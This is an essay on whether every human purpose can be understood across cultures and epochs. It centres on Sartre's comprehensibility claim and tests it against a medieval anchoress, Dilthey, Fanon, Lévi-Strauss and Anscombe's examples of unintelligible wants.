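# Can every human purpose be understood across cultures and epochs?

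## What does it mean to understand someone else's purpose?

A person's purpose is what that person is trying to achieve or to be. It may be as small as catching a train or as large as the plan of a life. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) claimed that, given enough information, any human being can understand the purpose (*projet*) of any other, whatever their culture or century. Historians and anthropologists assume something like this whenever they explain what people in distant times or places were trying to do. Philosophers have disputed the claim and, even more, what it would imply for morality. Much of the disagreement is about the word "understand", which covers several different achievements. A case from medieval England helps to distinguish them.

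### An anchoress at Shere

In 1329 a craftsman's daughter called Christine Carpenter asked the bishop of Winchester to let her become an anchoress, a woman who chooses to be shut for life in a cell beside a church to pray. The bishop agreed, and she entered a cell at the church of St James in Shere, Surrey. According to Diane Watt's *Christine Carpenter*, she broke her vow and left the cell within three years. She then asked the Pope for permission to return, and he seems to have granted it, on condition of penance and close supervision. Everything known about her comes from what the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography (2014) calls "three scant records".

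Becoming an anchorite was a severe choice, but nobody at the time would have thought it eccentric. Jones's *Rites of Enclosure* (2016) describes the vocation as an established part of religious life by the twelfth century. Mary Wellesley (2019), in the *London Review of Books*, puts the number of recluses in thirteenth-century England at about two hundred, with as many as three women to every man. Applicants had to show the bishop that they had good character, suited the contemplative life, and had their own means or a patron. In the ceremony, the new anchoress climbed into a grave dug inside the cell, the clergy sprinkled her with earth, and someone bolted the door. The commitment was voluntary, as the University of Notre Dame's *Buried Alive?* points out, and builders did not always brick up the entrance. Wymark of Frodsham, in Cheshire, lived in her cell for around fifty years.

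### Six things "understanding" can mean

A neighbour who knew the rules Christine lived by could have predicted that she would spend most days praying and sewing or doing other handwork, with food passed in through a window and waste taken out. The neighbour could have done this without any idea why anyone would want to live that way. The prediction failed when she walked out, but her leaving does not prove that the people of Shere had misunderstood the purpose of her enclosure. They may have understood it well and misjudged how long she could endure it.

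Explaining what caused a woman to become an anchoress is different from understanding her purpose. Wellesley suggests several causes for anchoresses in general, among them grief (some were widows), the dangers of childbirth, the misery of a forced marriage, and the standing that a recluse enjoyed in a church run by men. Matthew Topham, a reader, wrote to the London Review of Books to complain that these explanations were "diagnoses" and denied the women any agency. He is partly right. Grief that drives a woman into a cell works on her much as an illness would, and a historian could trace it without learning what she hoped to find inside. But a woman can also enter a cell in order to escape childbirth. Alice Wickenden argued along these lines in a later letter, citing how many women still die of pregnancy and labour. On her reading, the danger of childbirth is one of the anchoress's own reasons.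 Wellesley had also described enclosure as an act of love and a way of sharing in Christ's suffering, which Topham does not mention.

That brings in what the anchoress herself finds worth pursuing. The best witness is a book from half a century or so after Christine's enclosure, *The Scale of Perfection* by Walter Hilton, an Augustinian canon. The Middle English Texts Series edition dates it between about 1380 and 1396 and takes its first intended readers to have been female anchorites. In the opening chapter, *That the inward State of the Soul should be like the outward*, Hilton tells his reader outright what the walls are for. Bodily enclosure is a means to "a spiritual enclosure": as the cell keeps her body from company, so her heart should close itself to excessive love and fear of earthly things. Beyond that lies contemplation, which at its highest is knowing God and loving him as perfectly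 as anyone on earth can. Someone who has got this far can see why the black curtain over the window, the silence and the hard bed belong to a single undertaking. The anchoress's purpose has become intelligible, meaning that one can see what she finds worth pursuing in it, whether or not one agrees. (Whether Christine thought in Hilton's terms nobody knows. He was advising a different woman, decades later.)

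The Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky failed to understand the purpose of Christian ascetics. Image's *the anchoress stares at her grave* (2019) opens with his description of the ascetic's life as a "routine of useless and atrocious self-torture", the product of a "delirious brain". Lecky knew plenty of facts, having written a long history of European morals. He even gave a cause for the ascetic's behavior, but nowhere in the passage does he suggest that the ascetic was trying to achieve anything.

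A person can understand Hilton's aim as a proposition and still fail to imagine having it. Wellesley knelt in a surviving cell at Compton, not far from Shere, but later in her essay she still asks why anyone would want to spend decades inside her own grave. Picturing the cell is the easier part. To imagine pursuing what the anchoress pursued, one would have to picture the candle on the altar as what one most wanted to look at, and the dark as helpful.

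Sympathy is also different from understanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics*, the introduction of the word "empathy" made it easier to separate finding out what other people experience from the moral use one makes of that knowledge. Someone can feel sorry for Christine without any idea what she wanted, and an official who policed her second enclosure could have known exactly what she had vowed to seek and felt nothing for her.

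Finally, to endorse her purpose is to judge that she does well to pursue it. Hilton endorsed it within limits, since he thought salvation was equally open to people who stayed in the world. An atheist may find the same purpose perfectly intelligible but think it rests on a mistaken belief in God.

For Sartre, understanding another person's purpose means seeing what that person finds worth pursuing and imagining oneself pursuing it. He explained that to understand a distant person's purpose is to be able to "reconceive in himself" that purpose. This does not require endorsing it. One of his examples is a worker who joins a Christian trade union and so declares that resignation suits man best, since man's kingdom is not of this earth. Sartre, an atheist, could say what the worker saw in resignation without seeing anything in it himself. He also did not claim that understanding people's purposes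 lets us predict what they will do, since he thought they are always free to act otherwise.

### The comprehensibility claim and the universality argument

More exactly, the comprehensibility claim is that for any human purpose and any human being, there is some body of information with which that person could come to see what the purpose's owner finds worth pursuing. The claim might be true even if nobody in Shere ever understood Christine, because it requires only that they could have. The information needed may also vary between interpreters, and a nun would presumably need less of it than Lecky. But the claim covers every purpose and every person, so it would be false if even one person could not understand one purpose, however much that person learned.

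The premise of a universality argument is that everyone can understand a purpose, and the conclusion is that some values or reasons hold for everyone. Someone might argue, for instance, that because everyone can see what the anchoress finds good about contemplation, contemplation must have some value for everyone.

One can accept the comprehensibility claim and reject any such argument. If a man burns down his neighbour's barn in revenge, almost anyone can see what he finds worth pursuing, but few would conclude that everyone has a reason to burn the barn. A defender of the argument may answer that revenge does have some small value, which other considerations outweigh. That may be true, but the answer assumes something the comprehensibility claim does not, that whatever people can see as attractive from the inside is really good to some degree. A reader who thinks Hilton's anchoress was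 wrong about God will reject that assumption and still understand her.

Finding out what someone believes the purpose of life to be is a different kind of inquiry from finding out what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* uses this contrast to illustrate Berlin's view of philosophy. People know how to go about finding out what Luther believed the purpose of life to be, but the question of what the purpose of human life is belongs to philosophy, where, on Berlin's view, even the method of finding an answer is in doubt.

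Someone can also hold universal values without basing them on the claim that all human purposes are comprehensible. Hilton believed that salvation was open only to believers in Christ and closed to Jews and pagans. This doctrine applied to all human beings, but he did not base it on their ability to understand one another's lives. Refuting the comprehensibility claim would therefore remove one support for universal values but leave others.

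### Three opposing views

People who doubt Sartre's claim often have one of three views in mind, and only one of the three is in conflict with it.

The most modest claim is that values differ between cultures and epochs. People in fourteenth-century Surrey honoured a woman for entering a cell, whereas people there today would probably think she needed a doctor. Such differences are compatible with the claim that every human purpose can be understood, which would hardly be worth making if everyone wanted the same things. They are also compatible with arguments for universal values, unless those arguments conclude that everyone already *holds* the same values, because a value might apply to people who have never heard of it.

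Moral relativism goes further and holds that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a culture, an epoch or a person. A relativist would say that Christine's vow was right by the standards of her parish and that there is no standard outside all parishes by which to judge it. Since this is a thesis about the truth of judgements, a relativist can still be an excellent interpreter of other people's purposes. Sartre, straight after saying that one can understand the purpose of a person from any epoch, added that the absoluteness of the act of choosing "does not alter the relativity of each epoch". But relativism does deny the conclusion of the universality argument when the values in question are moral.

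Another view is that some ways of thinking cannot be translated into others. In its mild form, this is plainly true and compatible with the comprehensibility claim. For example, Hilton's word *styringe* has no exact modern equivalent, but the editor for the Middle English Texts Series explains it as an arousal of the emotions, usually towards sin but sometimes towards devotion, which is enough for a reader to follow the text. In its strong form, the view is that some concepts are so bound up with a way of life that no amount of learning would let an outsider understand them. If even one person frames a purpose in such concepts, the comprehensibility claim is false.

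A failure of translation would not by itself refute Sartre. Children learn their first language without translating it from anything, and an adult might likewise learn the anchoress's way of talking by living with it, even if modern English has no words for what they have learned. Sartre's opponent must also show that no one could learn it this way.

### Vico, Herder and Dilthey

The idea that people can know human affairs in a way they cannot know nature is much older than Sartre. Giambattista Vico (1668–1744), a professor of rhetoric in Naples, based it on the principle that one knows what one has made. In *The New Science*, he reasoned that only God knows nature, because God made it, but that human beings can come to know laws, customs and institutions, because they made them. By this reasoning, we can know the custom of enclosing anchoresses better than the stone of the cell. The argument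 has a gap, because medieval people made that custom and modern readers did not. To fill it, Vico appealed to the human mind, in whose "modifications" he expected to find the principles of every society. Yet he wrote that moderns cannot imagine how the earliest peoples thought and can understand it only with great toil, which suggests that he too distinguished understanding from imagining.

Johann Gottfried Herder (1744–1803) trusted the common mind much less. He held that concepts and values vary deeply between periods and peoples and, as *Herder, Johann Gottfried (1744–1803)* explains, to a lesser degree between individuals of the same time and place. Interpreters are therefore always tempted to assimilate other people's thoughts to their own. Hilton's English often invites this mistake. His "gracious" looks like a remark about manners but nearly always has to do with divine grace. Herder's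 remedy was to study how an author used words, in what circumstances and in which genre, and also to feel one's way in (*sich hineinfühlen*). In *This Too a Philosophy of History* (1774), he told the historian to enter into the age, the region and the whole history of a people before judging it from a word.

Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911), a German philosopher who learned from both men, turned the contrast into a principle of method. Natural scientists explain events by causal laws, which they have to conjecture because nobody experiences from within how one event in nature produces another. Scholars in the human sciences can understand people, because they know from their own lives how a wish leads to a plan, or a loss to a change of heart. A scholar who correlated the number of recluses with the number of widows would be explaining anchoresses in Dilthey's sense, and one who read Hilton to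 learn what enclosure was for would be understanding them. Most historians do both, which the method allows. Berlin, who with R. G. Collingwood carried this tradition into twentieth-century Britain, preferred to base the contrast on the inquirer's position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes as "We study nature from without, culture from within."

In his late writings Dilthey relied less on introspection. He now thought we understand others through what he called expressions, the words, gestures, buildings and institutions in which people leave traces of their inner lives. A slit in a chancel wall would count as one. Dilthey's own example was religious experience. He admitted that he and most of his contemporaries had little chance of having such experiences themselves, but he found that he could relive Luther's by reading his letters and the reports of people who had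 known him.

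## How does Sartre argue that every purpose can be understood?

Vico and Dilthey believed that people can understand one another across the centuries because their minds have something in common. Sartre denied that human beings share a fixed nature, yet he made a bolder claim than either of them, that every human purpose can be understood. He presented it in a lecture on 29 October 1945, organised by the club Maintenant at the Salle des Centraux in Paris. Nagel, in Paris, published the text in 1946 as *L'Existentialisme est un humanisme*.

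Most of the lecture is a reply to critics. Communists complained that existentialism begins with a solitary person thinking "I think" and never gets from there to solidarity with anyone else. Christians complained that a philosophy without God's commandments lets everyone do as they like and leaves nobody in a position to condemn them. The passage about other people's purposes belongs to the answer to the Communists. It is about a paragraph long, and its argument runs as follows:

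1. Human beings have no fixed nature.
2. Every human life nevertheless meets the same limits. One has to be in the world, to work there, to live among others and to die.
3. Every purpose is an attempt to surpass these limits, to widen them, to deny them or to accommodate oneself to them.
4. So no purpose is wholly foreign to anyone.
5. Anyone who has "sufficient information" can therefore conceive another person's purpose anew in himself.

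Just before this, Sartre argues that the Communists have misdescribed his starting point. He says that a person who thinks "I think" discovers other people along with himself and is as certain of them as of himself, since nobody can be spiteful or jealous unless others recognise him as such. If that is right, there are other people with purposes, but Sartre still needs the five steps to show that we can know what those purposes are.

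### The French words

Philip Mairet's English translation is loose in several places that affect the argument. He translates *projet* as "purpose", but the French word contains the verb "to throw". Sartre plays on this when he writes that a European can throw himself (*se jeter*) towards his limits as a distant stranger does. A *projet* need not be a conscious aim. Sartre says that the wish to join a party, write a book or marry is usually the outcome of an earlier and more spontaneous decision. An interpreter may therefore have to understand a purpose that the person who holds it has never put into words.

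Mairet's translation also leaves out one of the limits. It lists being in the world, labour and death, but the French adds having to be there among others (*au milieu d'autres*). Revenge, fame and love are all responses to other people, so they would be hard to fit into the scheme without this limit.

Mairet's translation contains another error, which obscures how this understanding is supposed to happen. In his version the European strives "out of a certain situation", as though he merely happened to be in a similar one. Sartre wrote that the European starts from a situation that he conceives (*une situation qu'il conçoit*). He must first picture the circumstances in which the other person acts before he can set off from them in the same direction. For this he needs *renseignements*, the kind of particulars one gets by making inquiries. Sartre never says in the lecture what they must include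 or how many would be enough.

Sartre adds that another person can find such a purpose again (*retrouver*), which Mairet translates as entertaining it "again and again". A person can find a purpose again in thought without living by it, and the English philosopher Bernard Williams later doubted that people can still live by many old outlooks.

Sartre says that every purpose has *une valeur universelle*, and a few lines later he explains that a purpose is universal "in this sense that every purpose is comprehensible to every man". The English phrase "of universal value" is the one most likely to mislead, because it suggests that every purpose is good for everyone. *Valeur* can also mean significance or validity.

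### Does a common condition make purposes intelligible?

Sartre denies that there is a human nature because he thinks it would have to be God's conception of man, like the conception a craftsman has of a paper-knife before making it, and God does not exist. This is a poor inference, because a species could have common dispositions that nobody had conceived in advance. But his claim that every purpose can be understood does not depend on denying human nature, since people who share a nature should find one another easier to understand. The denial does mean that Sartre cannot appeal to common desires or feelings, so his argument has to rest on the common limits alone.

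The limits may not be the same for everyone. Sartre's examples of different historical situations are a slave in a pagan society, a feudal baron and a proletarian, and the baron presumably did little work. One can reply that he lived off other people's work and had to keep them working. Death is a harder case. Sartre says that the limits have an objective side, because people meet and recognise them everywhere, and a subjective side, because they are nothing unless someone lives them. An atheist and Hilton's anchoress will both die, but he sees death as the end of everything he cares about, while she expects it to bring her fully what she has sought in the cell. Knowing that they will both die helps him very little to understand why she prays. For that he has to learn how she sees her death, because he does not share her view of it.

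The claim that every purpose responds to a limit is suspiciously easy to defend. Suppose a man spends his evenings restoring a broken clock. He may be pushing mortality back by making something that will outlast him, or he may have accepted it and be passing the time pleasantly, or he may be keeping busy to avoid thinking about it. Sartre's four verbs cover nearly every attitude a person can have to a limit, including ignoring it, so no fact about the man could count against the claim. It would have some content if it meant that every purpose is *about* a limit, but then it is probably false, since the man may just want the clock to work.

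If the claim means only that people pursue all their purposes within lives that have these limits, it is true but supports only a modest conclusion. Sartre does word his conclusion modestly, saying that "at least" none of these purposes is "wholly foreign" to him. Isaiah Berlin later said something similar about values. But a purpose can be baffling without being wholly foreign. I may know that a stranger had to eat and was afraid of dying, and still have no idea why he walked backwards round a temple.

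While Sartre was a prisoner, he got to know a Jesuit who had lost his father as a child and gone to a religious school on a scholarship, where he was made to feel like a charity case. At about eighteen the man had an unhappy love affair, and at twenty-two he failed his military examination. He took all this as a sign that worldly success was not for him and that God was calling him to religion, so he joined the order. Sartre tells the story to show that the man alone decided what the sign meant, since he could equally well have concluded that he should become a carpenter or a revolutionary.

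If the same misfortunes could have led the Jesuit to become a carpenter or a revolutionary, then knowing them does not tell us why he chose religious life. Nearly everyone has failed at something, but to understand this man one has to learn that some people believe in a God who sends messages, and that an examination result can be one of them. A person who had never met the idea of providence could share the Jesuit's problem completely and still not understand his answer. He could presumably be taught the idea, which is Sartre's point about information. But then the information makes the purpose intelligible, and the shared problem only gives the interpreter a place to start. For the claim to hold of every purpose, Sartre needs the further premise that, for any answer anyone has ever given to a common problem, an outsider could learn something that would let him see the point of it. Sartre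 asserts this when he says that there is "always some way" of understanding, but he does not argue for it.

### A universality that people make

Sartre concludes that there is a human universality, but that it is not given, because it "is being perpetually made". This seems at first to conflict with his claim that everyone can understand every purpose, since that ability would be given in advance. The most natural reading is that people already have the ability and make the universality by using it. A purpose that nobody tried to understand would still be comprehensible, but it would not have helped bring people together.

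Sartre says that a person also makes this universality by choosing himself. This draws on his argument earlier in the lecture that whoever chooses something affirms its value for everybody. A man who marries and has children, for instance, commits all of humanity to monogamy. By the same argument, a monk who chooses celibacy commits humanity to celibacy. The husband and the monk can understand each other's purposes and still disagree, so the argument about what people consider good for everyone is separate from the claim that they can understand one another.

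Sartre admits this a paragraph later, when he says that his argument "does not completely refute the charge of subjectivism". Critics can still object that there is no reason to prefer one purpose to another, and he partly agrees with them. Mairet's translation obscures how much he concedes. In the English, when a man chooses his purpose clearly and sincerely, "it is impossible for him to prefer another", which sounds like a remark about his psychology. In the French, it is impossible for anyone, including an onlooker, to prefer another purpose to his. Earlier in the lecture, Sartre had imagined people deciding to establish Fascism after his death. In that case, he said, Fascism would be the truth of man, "and so much the worse for us". We can understand the Fascist's purpose as well as anybody's, but understanding it gives us no ground for condemning it.

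For that he turns to an argument about freedom. Someone who admits that values come from his own choice can consistently will only one thing as their foundation, namely freedom. As soon as he commits himself to anything, his freedom depends on other people's and theirs on his. So he cannot make his own freedom his aim without making theirs his aim too, and he can pass judgement on people who deceive themselves about being free. Nobody in this argument has to understand a stranger's purpose. One could accept all of it and think that most foreigners are inscrutable, or reject all of it and keep the comprehensibility claim. (It has weaknesses of its own. A slave owner's freedom to do as he likes depends on his slaves' labour, and he may reasonably think that their freedom would be the end of it.)

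### Maggie Tulliver and La Sanseverina

Sartre illustrates his standard with two women from nineteenth-century novels. Maggie Tulliver, in George Eliot's *The Mill on the Floss*, loves Stephen, who is engaged to someone else, but she gives him up in the name of human solidarity. La Sanseverina, the duchess in Stendhal's *The Charterhouse of Parma*, believes that passion is what gives people their worth. Sartre imagines her in Maggie's place and says she would take Stephen and sacrifice the fiancée, just as she would sacrifice herself if her passion required it. He calls the two moralities clearly opposed but claims they are equivalent, because in both cases the overriding aim is freedom.

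He then imagines two other women. One gives up her lover out of resignation, and the other desires an engaged man and takes him without caring about the engagement. Outwardly, the first acts like Maggie and the second like the duchess. But Sartre thinks Maggie and the duchess are much closer to each other than either is to the woman who acts like her.

So understanding does play a part in Sartre's moral judgements. An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which of the four women he is judging; he also has to know what she was trying to do. This creates some difficulty for Sartre, because he has also said that a man is nothing but the sum of his actions and that there is no love apart from the deeds of love. Presumably he would answer that a whole life is much less ambiguous than one act, and that Maggie's other actions would show that she was not simply resigned. Even so, the actions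 have to be taken together with what she meant by them. According to Sass (2014), in *A noção de compreensão na filosofia de Sartre*, Sartre holds that one cannot understand what people do apart from the intentions behind it.

Sartre judges the two moralities equivalent by the standard of freedom, but by that standard the verdict looks wrong. He had just argued that nobody can will his own freedom without willing that of others. Yet he calls Stephen's fiancée insignificant and a little goose, and he lets the duchess sacrifice her without comment. If "others" includes the fiancée, Maggie respects a freedom that the duchess violates.

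### Back to the conditions and forward to the aim

In 1957 Sartre returned to the subject in *Search for a Method*, an essay that later became the prelude to his *Critique of Dialectical Reason* (1960). Crittenden's *The Singular Universal in Jean-Paul Sartre* explains the essay's account of understanding through everyday actions, such as opening a window in a crowded room or drinking a glass of water after coming in from the heat. Understanding these actions takes no special talent or faculty of intuition. The observer goes back to the conditions the person started from (an airless room) and forward to the result the person wants (fresh air), and sees the action as the way from one to the other. Sartre calls these movements regressive and progressive, and says that comprehension involves both at once.

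Cormann and Englebert, in *Compréhension en spirale(s)*, trace Sartre's approach to the last lines of his short 1939 book on the emotions. There he hoped to combine psychology, which works backwards from the facts, with a philosophical description of what an emotion essentially is, but he thought the two would probably never meet. Twenty years later, with help from the Marxist Henri Lefebvre, he believed he had brought them together. He now said that people preserve their situation in going beyond it, and that what matters is what they manage to make of what others have made of them.

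This repairs much of what was wrong with the lecture. In 1945 Sartre had every purpose start from a few limits that everybody shares, which were too general to explain why the Jesuit became a Jesuit. Now he has it start from a particular childhood, class and language. Sartre writes that the individual lives inside a culture rather than having it stamped on him from outside. An interpreter therefore has to understand the Jesuit's Catholicism before he can understand how the man went from his failures to his vocation.

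Sartre's main case was the novelist Gustave Flaubert. In the first version of Sartre's account, as Melaney (2009) summarises it in *Sartre's Phenomenology of History*, Flaubert chose literature while competing bitterly with an older brother who had already won their father's esteem, and that choice set the terms of the rest of his life. His novel *Madame Bovary* is a clue to this history. After studying it, a critic can use it as a hypothesis about Flaubert's life, look for what in that life might have produced it, and then return to it. Sartre did not think that biography would fully explain the novel, which has meanings that Flaubert's childhood does not account for.

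Sartre expanded the case into *The Family Idiot*, three volumes of which appeared in the early 1970s. Their more than three thousand pages cover Flaubert's parents, his passivity, his retreat into imagination and his collapse at his brother's feet near Pont-l'Évêque in 1844. By then Sartre was claiming far more than he had in the lecture. Crittenden reports that he wanted to show that "one can manage to understand another man perfectly", given all the necessary elements.

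Sartre never wrote the fourth volume of his study of Flaubert, in which a close study of *Madame Bovary* was to draw everything together. Crittenden thinks he could not have written it. The published volumes mostly work backwards from the facts to their conditions, with some success, but the forward movement was supposed to end in a single meaning for the whole man and his age. Sartre had stopped at the same point in the second volume of the *Critique*, which was meant to find such a meaning for history in general. Crittenden acknowledges that Sartre's failing health is also part of why the Flaubert study is unfinished, so the missing volume is only partial evidence against the method. But the aim looks impossible, because it would require a complete account of the society as well as the man, and such an account has no obvious stopping point.

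This doesn't directly count against the claim of 1945, which never promised perfect understanding. I can see why someone opens a window without knowing what in his upbringing made him dislike stuffy rooms. Flaubert's case raises the more awkward problem of how an interpreter can tell that he is right. Sartre said that he wanted the study read as a novel, though a true one. Flaubert left a great deal of evidence about himself, but Sartre still had to imagine much of the childhood, and another biographer could imagine it differently and produce an equally coherent account. So even when an interpreter has conceived a purpose anew in himself, it may never have been the other person's.

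Sartre (1960), in *The Search for Method (1st part)*, sides with the Danish Christian thinker Søren Kierkegaard against Hegel in holding that grief, need, passion and pain are realities that knowledge can neither surpass nor change. Someone could therefore know everything about a mourner and still not grasp the grief, so a barrier between people can remain even when no facts are missing. This matters little for many purposes, since anyone can see why a person would want relief from pain. It matters more when a person finds worth in the suffering itself, as an anchoress might who hoped to share in Christ's. Sartre would probably answer that comprehension is not a kind of knowledge in this sense. Crittenden quotes him describing it as a way of living and as the human relation that unites us to another person. That may be so, but it does not show that this relation lets us grasp another person's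 grief.

People also fail to understand because they do not want to. In *The Search for Method (2nd part)* (1960), Sartre complains that the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács has everything he needs to understand Heidegger but will not do it, because he would have to read him and grasp the meaning of the sentences one by one. In the lecture, Sartre had mentioned only information as a condition for understanding, but a reader who has the information may still need patience and a willingness to find that an opponent had a point.

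### Who understands whom?

In all of Sartre's 1945 examples, a European understands the purpose of a Chinese person, an Indian or a Black African. Sartre at first refers to the African with a racial term that is now offensive. A little further on, he lists people whom there is always some way of understanding, and he puts foreigners beside children, people with intellectual disabilities and members of societies that Europeans then considered backward. This vocabulary was common in colonial France. The grouping is more revealing, because it treats a foreigner as someone who cannot be expected to explain himself. Sartre's use of *même* ("even") to introduce the non-European cases is also more revealing than the vocabulary.

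Sartre's general formula is symmetrical, since it says that every human being can understand every purpose. One could therefore drop his examples and say that a reader in Shanghai can understand Sartre. That would fix the wording, but a more serious objection remains. If the European interprets others and nobody interprets him, he has no occasion to notice that his ideas about work, death and other people are one version among several, and he may mistake them for the human condition.

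Sartre had diagnosed this mistake in others at almost the same time. Gomez-Muller (2015), in *La critique sartrienne de l'universel abstrait*, discusses the essay on antisemitism that Sartre began in 1944 and published in 1946. In it he compares the antisemite with a certain kind of liberal democrat. The antisemite wants to destroy the Jew as a human being and leave only the outcast. The democrat defends the Jew's rights, but as the rights of an abstract human being with no religion, family or community, and so wants to destroy him as a Jew. Gomez-Muller draws out the political point that the "nation" into which the Jew is to dissolve has a language and customs of its own, which pass for neutral because they are those of the majority. Against this Sartre proposed what he called a concrete liberalism, under which Jews, Arabs and Black people would take part in society as Jews, Arabs and Black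 people. (Gomez-Muller notes that Sartre remained ambiguous about whether Jews would eventually assimilate.)

The lecture's argument can be read either way. An interpreter who settles for knowing that an African farmer works, lives among others and will die treats him much as the democrat treats the Jew. But Sartre also asks the interpreter to learn enough to imagine the farmer's own situation, which means understanding the farmer as a concrete person. Two of Sartre's critics disputed whether he followed his own advice.

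Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique, criticized Sartre in *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952). In 1948 Sartre had written *Black Orpheus*, a preface to an anthology of Black poets writing in French. He admired the poets, but he described Négritude, their affirmation of Black identity and culture, as a passing stage between white supremacy and a future society without races. Fanon needed to commit himself to Négritude without reserve, and he felt that Sartre had taken this from him by calling it a necessary step towards something else. He added that Sartre had forgotten that a Black man suffers in his body differently from a white man. Sartre had assigned the poets' purpose a place in history but had missed what it was like to have it, which his own account of understanding requires. Fanon's complaint is evidence that one well-informed and friendly European misunderstood the purpose,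 but not that every European must, and Fanon's own book supplies much of the information Sartre lacked.

The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss devoted the last chapter of *The Savage Mind* (1962) to Sartre's *Critique of Dialectical Reason*. One case they disagreed about came from Ambrym, an island in what is now Vanuatu, where people had explained their marriage rules to a visiting anthropologist by drawing a diagram on the ground. Sartre denied that they were really thinking as they drew. He considered the drawing manual work, guided by a knowledge of the system that they could not put into words. Lévi-Strauss replied that Sartre would then have to say the same of a professor at the École Polytechnique who proves a theorem at the blackboard. This is a good reply, because Sartre had treated the same activity as reasoning in one man and as mere habit in another, and it is hard to see any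 difference between them except where they lived.

Lévi-Strauss thought Sartre's mistake was to start from the "I think", because someone who begins by looking into himself takes the certainties of his own society for truths about mankind. He still thought distant peoples could be understood, and he spent his career making sense of them. He looked for patterns that connect one society's myths and marriage rules with another's, and the people who live by these patterns need not be aware of them. Finding such patterns is different from seeing what somebody finds worth pursuing. Even if he was right that this is the better way to study a society, it leaves open what a particular man on Ambrym hoped for from his marriage.

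Sartre's writings on colonialism answer part of this. *Black Orpheus*, which Fanon criticised, opens by telling white readers that for thousands of years they have enjoyed the privilege of seeing without being seen, and that Black people are now looking back at them. In his 1961 preface to Fanon's *The Wretched of the Earth*, Sartre warned Europeans that the book was not addressed to them but urged them to read it anyway, to see what they had become in the eyes of the people they had colonised. Here the colonised understand the European's purposes better than he does himself. Sartre also came to insist that interpreters have a position of their own. He criticised the sociologist who joins a group knowing that he will leave and write up his observations, and in *Search for a Method* he accused the Marxists of leaving the questioner out of the inquiry.

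These texts answer the complaint that understanding runs in only one direction, but they do much less to answer Fanon's complaint about *Black Orpheus*. Although Sartre took the idea from Fanon, in the 1961 preface he was again the one explaining to Europe how violence remakes the colonised as human beings.

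## Are there purposes that no one could understand?

Philosophers have invented several people whose wants seem impossible to understand. Few of these philosophers were thinking of Sartre, but their examples bear on his claim because they raise the question of whether someone can want a thing without seeing anything good in it.

### A saucer of mud

The most famous of these wants comes from *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In her main example, a man is moving his arm up and down. Why? He is working a pump. Why? He is filling the water tank of a house. Why? Someone has poisoned the water, and it will kill the people inside. They lead a murderous regime, and he hopes that better men will replace them. Each answer gives the intention behind the action that the previous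 answer described.

"For no particular reason" is sometimes a good answer, for instance when someone is asked why they are doodling. But if a man collects all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof and then says he did it for no particular reason, Anscombe thinks his answer makes no sense. She holds that although the words are clear, we cannot understand the man who says them.

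Anscombe treats wants in the same way. She suggests testing the belief that a person can want anything at all by telling someone that you want a saucer of mud. When they ask what for, you say that you don't want it for anything, you just want it. A listener who took you seriously would try to find out what seemed desirable about the mud. Perhaps it is a symbol of something, or you find it delightful, or you would like to have something to call your own. Anscombe calls each of these a desirability characterisation, a description that shows what is good about a thing in the eyes of the person who wants it. Once you have given one, there is no point in asking "What for?" again. The listener may doubt that mud is delightful, or ask what is so delightful about it, but it would be odd to ask what you want delight *for*. If you reject every such description and insist that you just want the mud,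 Anscombe thinks you are talking nonsense.

This test is lenient because it leaves open which things are good. Anscombe repeats a scholastic tag, *bonum est multiplex*, meaning that good takes many forms. She even thinks that Milton's Satan passes when he says "Evil, be thou my good". If asked what is good about evil, he can answer that by choosing it he keeps his will free and submits to nobody. The test also does not require anyone to want what they can see is good, so a person may agree that oysters are delicious without wanting any.

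### The Nazi's last hour

Another of Anscombe's examples shows that the test has little to do with morality. Enemies have trapped a committed Nazi and are certain to kill him. He sets up a mortar to kill some Jewish children nearby. If we ask why he chose that spot, he can say that it suits a mortar. If we ask why he is using a mortar, he can say that it is the best way to kill the children. If we ask why he wants to kill them, he can say, "It befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews." There is then no further "What for?" to ask, just as there would be none if he had said that something was delicious. He has explained that he sees the killing as the fitting way for a man like him to die.

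A purpose can be both intelligible and evil. Anscombe says that one can attack the Nazi's reasoning even if it contains no fallacy. The obvious target is its premise, since one can deny that being a Nazi makes anything fitting, or that anyone should be a Nazi.

The example also shows that an answer can end the questions while the listener still understands little. Most people know what it is to think that an action befits a soldier or a priest, so they can follow the Nazi's answer that far, but they may still not see how murdering children could seem fitting to anyone. To see that, they would have to learn what he believes about Jews and what he has been taught to admire, then try to imagine believing and admiring the same things. A desirability characterisation is therefore necessary for understanding a purpose in Anscombe's sense, but hearing one isn't always enough.

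In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer mentions the Nazi and the mud collector as people whose wants philosophers have suggested are unintelligible in themselves. He is mistaken about the Nazi, because Anscombe's point in her book depends on the contrast between the Nazi, who has an answer to "What for?", and the mud collector, who has none.

### Pins, radios and blades of grass

Three later examples help to separate the things that can go wrong when we try to understand a want.

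Isaiah Berlin's three-page comment *Rationality of Value Judgments* (1964) describes a man who pushes pins into people. He likes pushing pins into resilient surfaces and does not care whether the surface is a tennis ball or human skin. He has no wish to hurt anybody. He could pass Anscombe's test by saying that he enjoys the feeling of the pin going in, which is no stranger than enjoying the pop of bubble wrap. A sadist would be more wicked but easier to understand, because the victim's pain matters to him, though in the wrong way. We can see what attracts Berlin's man and still find him incomprehensible, because the difference between a ball and a person, which would stop almost anyone else, does not register with him.

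In his essay *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), the American philosopher Warren Quinn imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not want music or news, or even to hear a sound. Quinn was arguing against the theory that a desire is simply a disposition to act, and that having one gives a person a reason to act on it. In the example he has only the disposition, which does not seem to give him any reason to turn on a radio. Someone who knew about this state could predict his behaviour and still see no point in it.

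A post on the blog Atheist Ethicist (2018) compares this "Radioman" with a "Radiowoman", who also turns on every radio within reach, but does so because having them on seems good to her. The prospect attracts her and hearing them satisfies her, so she has a taste that Radioman lacks, though a peculiar one. Another post on the blog reports an argument by the philosophers Döring and Eker that desires are supposed to make sense of what people do intentionally. By that standard, Radioman's disposition is not a desire.

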